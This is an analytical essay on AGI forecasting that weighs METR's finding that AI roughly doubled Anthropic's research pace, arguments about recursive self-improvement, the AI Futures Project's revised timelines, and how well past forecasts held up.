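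Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% estimate (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) and the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR says much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. Readers therefore have to take the most important number largely on trust, although an independent group that has seen the data is a better source than a company's press release.

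Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger gain for individual researchers. Training runs are growing no faster than before, so software progress must have become roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times the labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner at that pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten times, as if each researcher did ten days of work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

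Another rough check is the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By Kwa's (2026) reasoning, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with that reasoning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

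Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress runs at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. The company says it may reach that threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

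### Other explanations for the faster pace

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, so Anthropic may just have benefited in the same way from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to coding agents, which were too weak to help much at the time.

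This explanation fits the public scores well, as well as METR's view that non-AI factors mattered more at first. But METR had seen internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. Anthropic has redacted the evidence needed to check that judgment.

Tadepalli accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but disputes how much of the progress is due to AI. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and computing both triple, software progress also triples, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% would reduce AI's share to 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's estimate of less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can expand its experiments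 faster than its final training runs.

The division between AI labour and computing matters to forecasters because the two may not grow at the same rate. AI labour may keep growing as models improve. Computing for experiments uses the same supply of chips as training and serving paying customers, so it can't grow much faster than that supply for long. The more of the acceleration that came from computing, the sooner limits on money and chips will slow it.

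### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how the company allocates its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measures automation. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

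Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, also reports the 26% figure.

Models from one family did both the investigating and the rating, so a shared bias could raise or lower every score. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% corresponded to researchers' time and Claude did all of that work instantly, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. A tenfold gain in labour would have to come mostly from the work that people still lead with Claude's help.

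Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the index's trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is another extrapolation, so it faces the usual doubts about premise 2. The tasks Claude took over first were presumably the easiest, and the remaining ones probably require more judgment, where models still lag.

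### Naam's case against a rapid takeoff

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues, based partly on OpenAI's task data, that benchmark gains turn into much smaller gains on real research, and that each further gain takes more resources because ideas get harder to find. Companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

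Naam's estimate corresponds to a current feedback strength of between 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale where feedback sustains itself at 1. In the simplest case, an improvement in AI would lead to a second improvement 10–20% as large as the first, then a third 1–4% as large as the first, and so on. Together, these later improvements would add between 11% and 25% to the original gain before the process faded.

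Naam also doubts that companies can make up for weak feedback by running more AI researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) finds that adding agents in parallel mostly solves problems faster and does much less to help solve harder ones. The gains on hard problems shrink quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. That would undermine the assumption behind r that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research done.

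Naam published the first essay in September and saw no sign of acceleration at that point. METR's assessment, six weeks later, is good evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic, but weaker evidence against the estimate of the feedback's strength. A twofold speed-up shows how much AI helps today, but a takeoff would also require each improvement to increase that help by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

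In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates these questions by splitting the feedback loop into steps. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the step from models to labour is much stronger than it had seemed. The evidence on the step from labour to total effort has changed less. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still appear at higher speeds. Many new algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past algorithms. Davidson therefore became much more confident that automated research will come soon, but only moderately more confident that it will set off an explosion.

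The loop's strength is the product of its steps, so moderate errors in each can compound into a large one. If all three steps were about 70% stronger than Naam assumes, the loop would be five times as strong, which could be just enough for it to sustain itself. Naam's threshold is therefore closer than "five to ten times" makes it sound, though he could just as well have overestimated the steps.

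### Whether skill in research is enough

Automated AI research leads to AGI only if it can supply the abilities that the automated researchers lack. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how useful they are at work. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends on the automated researchers finding a way to provide these abilities.

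AI that speeds up AI research might well speed up the development of methods that let models keep learning on the job, and of better training for law or medicine, because these would be products of AI research too. Even on the narrow-gains view, a research team working ten times faster could create training for many more kinds of work than today's teams can.

The METR note lists research-specific skills, along with shortages of data and computing, as reasons why acceleration might fizzle out. It describes none of them as overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The difficulty is greatest where training needs results from the outside world. An automated team could design a training method for hospital managers in a day, but it would have to wait months to learn whether their decisions had helped patients. Faster research would not shorten that wait unless it produced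 models that need far fewer examples.

### What the next year could show

METR's time horizons will probably not show by the end of 2027 whether their growth is accelerating. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow 10-fold in a year. If they start at that rate but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they grow 14-fold, and METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish the two. After two years the factors would be about 100 and 1,400, a gap large enough to detect easily.

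Anthropic's rate of progress is a better early sign. If it rises from twice the old rate to three or four times, while computing power for training and experiments grows no faster than before, the feedback is stronger than Naam thinks. If it stays near twice the old rate even though Claude leads much more than 26% of the research, the bottleneck objection gains support, because more automation would be adding little speed. A return towards the old rate would support Naam's view, and would also fit nostalgebraist's theory that reinforcement learning gave a one-time gain.

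OpenAI offers a comparison because it has already had its jump from reasoning models. If it has a second jump when its agents do much more of its research, the late arrival of a known method would hardly explain it. If no second jump comes even as those agents improve, AI probably contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this sooner by publishing how fast its computing power for experiments has grown, since Tadepalli's objection depends on that number.

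## How each side's premises produce its dates

To get a date for AGI from a trend line, a forecaster must decide how far along the line AGI lies. That decision is premise 4, and forecasters who have worked on it for years haven't settled it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how the AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite horizon does.

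### How the threshold moves the date

One candidate is a horizon of a work-year, or 2,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 2,000 hours would take log₂(2,000/12), or 7.4, more doublings. The trend gets there in about April 2028 at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in about May 2030 at the long-run pace of seven months.

Starting from the newest measurement changes the dates little. Faisal puts the horizon at about a work week in November 2026, which leaves 5.6 doublings and gives July 2028 or early 2030. The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds. For illustration only, one row applies Naam's 33-fold ratio as a constant gap between benchmarks and real work, which adds five doublings.

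| Horizon required | Doublings beyond a work week | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1.0 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| One working month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One work-year | 5.6 | July 2028 | early 2030 |
| Three work-years | 7.2 | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| One work-year, with a 33-fold gap | 10.7 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 125 work-years | 12.6 | August 2030 | early 2034 |

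The first row comes from Cotra's argument that longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. A project that takes one person a month divides more easily, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If this always held, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A two-month horizon is about three doublings beyond a work week, so even then the threshold could be much lower than a work-year.

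Other arguments raise the threshold. If AGI means beating people at tasks of every length, the required horizon is infinite, and steady exponential growth gives no date because it never reaches infinity. A curve that levels off below the chosen threshold gives no date either.

Because of these difficulties, the AI Futures Project now prefers a measure with a clearer endpoint: coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of one means no help, so in the simplest version the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May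 2028.

The date depends less on the end value here than it did with the time horizon. Raising that value from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, delays the date by under four months. But the starting value is much harder to measure. Using Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, taken from METR's developer trial, moves the date to 2030, while using the average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey moves it to September 2027.

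The project's third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging, but it admits that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three unconnected teams had supplied the numbers.

### Two questions instead of one

The dispute is easier to follow as two separate questions than as a split between believers in AGI and sceptics, which is how people often describe it. The first question is whether current AI has a general ability. The second is whether growth will continue or even become self-reinforcing. Someone can answer yes to either one and no to the other.

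Kokotajlo answers yes to both. In a November debate published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he called full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly more likely than not, and expected the weaknesses of current models, such as how much data they need, to "melt away" as progress accelerates. His opponent, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, which implies quite broad ability. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

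The table places six people based on their arguments. None of them uses these labels. Erdil's placement is the least certain because he said little directly about general ability.

| | Growth continues or feeds on itself | Growth slows or depends on scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability is general** | Kokotajlo: automated AI research probably in 2027 | Erdil: full automation around 2040 |
| **Gains are narrow** | Patel: AI at expert level in every field by 2030 | Naam: rapid progress but no imminent takeoff; Narayanan and Kapoor: change over decades |

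The two cells with one yes and one no show why a view of current AI doesn't determine a date for AGI. Patel thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities but expects automated researchers to supply them. Erdil's long forecast requires only that progress keep depending on computing and real-world data, whose supply grows slowly compared with software, so it is compatible with AI having broad skills.

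Erdil and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up AI research and the feedback sustains itself for many orders of magnitude without more chips or data. Erdil describes it as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

Those probabilities are closer than the dates suggest. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 through a takeoff, and otherwise expects a slow path that puts the median at 2040. If new evidence raises the chance of a takeoff to 51%, the median moves more than a decade earlier, to before 2029, even though the forecaster's view of the slow path hasn't changed. When a forecast has two such different paths, the chance assigned to each is more informative than the median.

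### Why the AI Futures Project kept changing its dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The model behind the scenario gave December 2028, but Lifland added time for mistakes and limitations that nobody had yet identified.

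The project has since moved its dates both earlier and later. Its forecasts from August 2026 onward assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, without regulation or a voluntary slowdown. Its earlier forecasts were less clear about this.

| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated |
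| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | horizons double faster; Kokotajlo lowers the threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding uplift and revenue join the time horizon |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone | AI already speeds up research much more than expected |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) placed full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed smaller gains from partly automating AI research.

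In their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted METR's new set of tasks and added recent models. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a plain exponential starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of a little over an hour, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months and the lower threshold by about six. Most of the shift therefore came from measured growth, but about a quarter came from his judgment about what one strong model implied.

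By August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were just over two years apart, but their distributions differed much more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, whereas Lifland reached 90% only in October 2070. Lifland takes the possibility that progress stalls for decades more seriously than a comparison of their medians would suggest.

### The November revision

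*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, contains the largest change. All of the forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are the most aggressive, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

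Their main evidence is an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Anthropic's pace doubled, and METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In the most aggressive version of the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

An outcome so unlikely under a model is evidence against the model, but it can also be a reason to doubt the measurement. If AI's share is still 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies that AI contributes a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues assume a speed-up of 1.2 for May in one of their calculations, so if the true value is at the bottom of METR's range, little may have changed since then.

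The forecasters then made a new forecast with the model that had failed this test, keeping only the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But they come from the edge of the original distribution, where several assumptions are far from the values the forecasters thought most likely. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Until they know why, February 2027 deserves less weight than their simpler extrapolations, most of which fall between July 2027 and mid-2028.

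Some of these simpler methods don't need research to accelerate further. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and still reaches the superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out and gives late 2027. But several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so a bias in that evidence could shift their dates in the same direction.

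Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points to a gap later in the argument. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, but many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches experts at everything. They expect that step to depend on data from outside AI research. METR's assessment doesn't address that step, so people who doubted it in October had no reason to stop doubting it in November.

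Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. An earlier calculation had explained it by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. Those assumptions imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies AI made researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since GPT-5.2 is itself a useful assistant and the companies differ, but those differences don't easily explain so large a gap.

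Even commentators who worry a great deal about AI disagree about how far to extrapolate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

### What changed Patel's mind

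Patel reversed position for a different reason, mainly progress in mathematics, though the argument also cites METR's report. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics.

AI is best at well-defined mathematical problems and has done much less to propose new theories. Patel accepts this and argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof without new ideas may disappoint them. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they will use one that works even if nobody can explain it. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks that someone could have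 invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas already in circulation, and current models are good at searching persistently through known ideas.

This changes Patel's view of how AGI could arrive, but he still thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that a model like GPT-6 could already automate white-collar work. The analogy with mathematics is weak in one respect. A computer can check a proof with little computing, but a researcher can test a new training method only by training a model, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. If most important ideas take a lot of computing to test, automated research will progress less like mathematics and more like the computing-limited process that Erdil expects.

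Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of chatbots on human feedback, gives an even shorter timeline. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He still thinks it more likely that this won't happen within the year. The premise is again the feedback loop. Erdil named belief in a software-only singularity as his main disagreement with both Christiano and Kokotajlo.

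### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slower change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from getting organisations to adopt them, which is slower. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around it. In medicine and other risky fields, adoption also has to wait for evidence that a system is safe.

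On this account, an AI could pass any proposed test for AGI and the economy might change little soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept METR's trend and still reject the dates others derive from it. They don't offer their own date for AGI because they doubt that it is a useful milestone. They also expect AI's performance on some tasks to be limited, however capable it becomes. In forecasting world events, for instance, much of the remaining error may come from chance, which would leave little room to outperform skilled people.

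Their argument is strong where adoption involves hospitals, regulators or customers, but weaker against the indirect route, because an AI company can adopt its own tools within weeks and needs nobody's approval to automate its research. They would have to show that AI research needs slow learning from the outside world. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised by METR's November finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

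Many researchers share some of this scepticism. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, so the answers don't imply a date. Someone who expects a new method in 2028 would answer the same way as someone who expects AGI in 2100. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the survey came out, and many respondents may have had larger pretraining runs in mind.

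Surveys that ask for dates give much later ones than the AI Futures Project. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a 2023 survey of researchers was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The 13-year change in the first median suggests that respondents were not firmly committed to their estimates. Rewording the question while keeping the same definition can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

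In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem. AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. This error is a reason to discount the same community's distant dates for other abilities, though perhaps less for those that depend on physical work or slow feedback, where there have been fewer surprises from AI.

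### Who has forecast well so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Someone who had assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

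Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but two of his five formal forecasts still greatly underestimated it. The table shows those two and two by other forecasters.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
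| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These misses largely share one cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends, and the fast one continued. Forecasters who had bet on the fast trend would have looked good on nearly every benchmark, so their success across the table would be closer to one correct bet than to four.

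The same forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this combination of fast progress on benchmarks and a mostly unchanged economy. AI revenue fits their account less well, because it measures how much customers pay to use AI and grew faster than superforecasters expected.

Cotra raised a forecast that was too low, but the revision may turn out to be further off. The January forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The measured horizon in November was about 40 hours, the original 80th percentile. Even if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December.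 A stronger model could still bring the horizon closer to the revised forecast, and METR can't measure horizons of this length precisely.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. By August the estimate of the overall pace had risen to 70–90%, but the prediction that China would merge its main AI projects by mid-2026 had apparently failed.

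The grade is respectable for a scenario that many readers had considered wild. But the estimated speed-up of AI research was far behind schedule in August, and in November Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of schedule. Either AI research changed very quickly in three months or the two estimates measure different things. Nobody can yet reliably grade this speed-up, which matters more than any other quantity to the later part of the scenario.

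Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made a simpler extrapolation in September 2025, extending METR's trend to predict that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February, at a 50% success rate. A second prediction, that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, is harder to score because "match" could mean producing a document that experts rate as highly as a colleague's or doing the colleague's job for a month.

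That difference also explains why a good record over one or two years only partly supports a date for AGI. The successful forecasts test premises 1 and 2 over a few doublings, mostly on tasks that a program can score. They provide little evidence about whether skill at those tasks carries over to other work (premise 3), and nobody has been able to test a threshold for AGI (premise 4). Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

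Short-range results also can't show which forecaster is right about AGI when all of them expected the same results. In early 2026, someone who expected the horizon to double every four months and set the threshold for AGI at a work-month would have forecast AGI for 2027, while someone who used the same trend but required 125 work-years would have forecast it for late 2030. A third person, who thought that no horizon in software marks AGI, might have said 2050. All three would have correctly predicted a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for autumn 2026.
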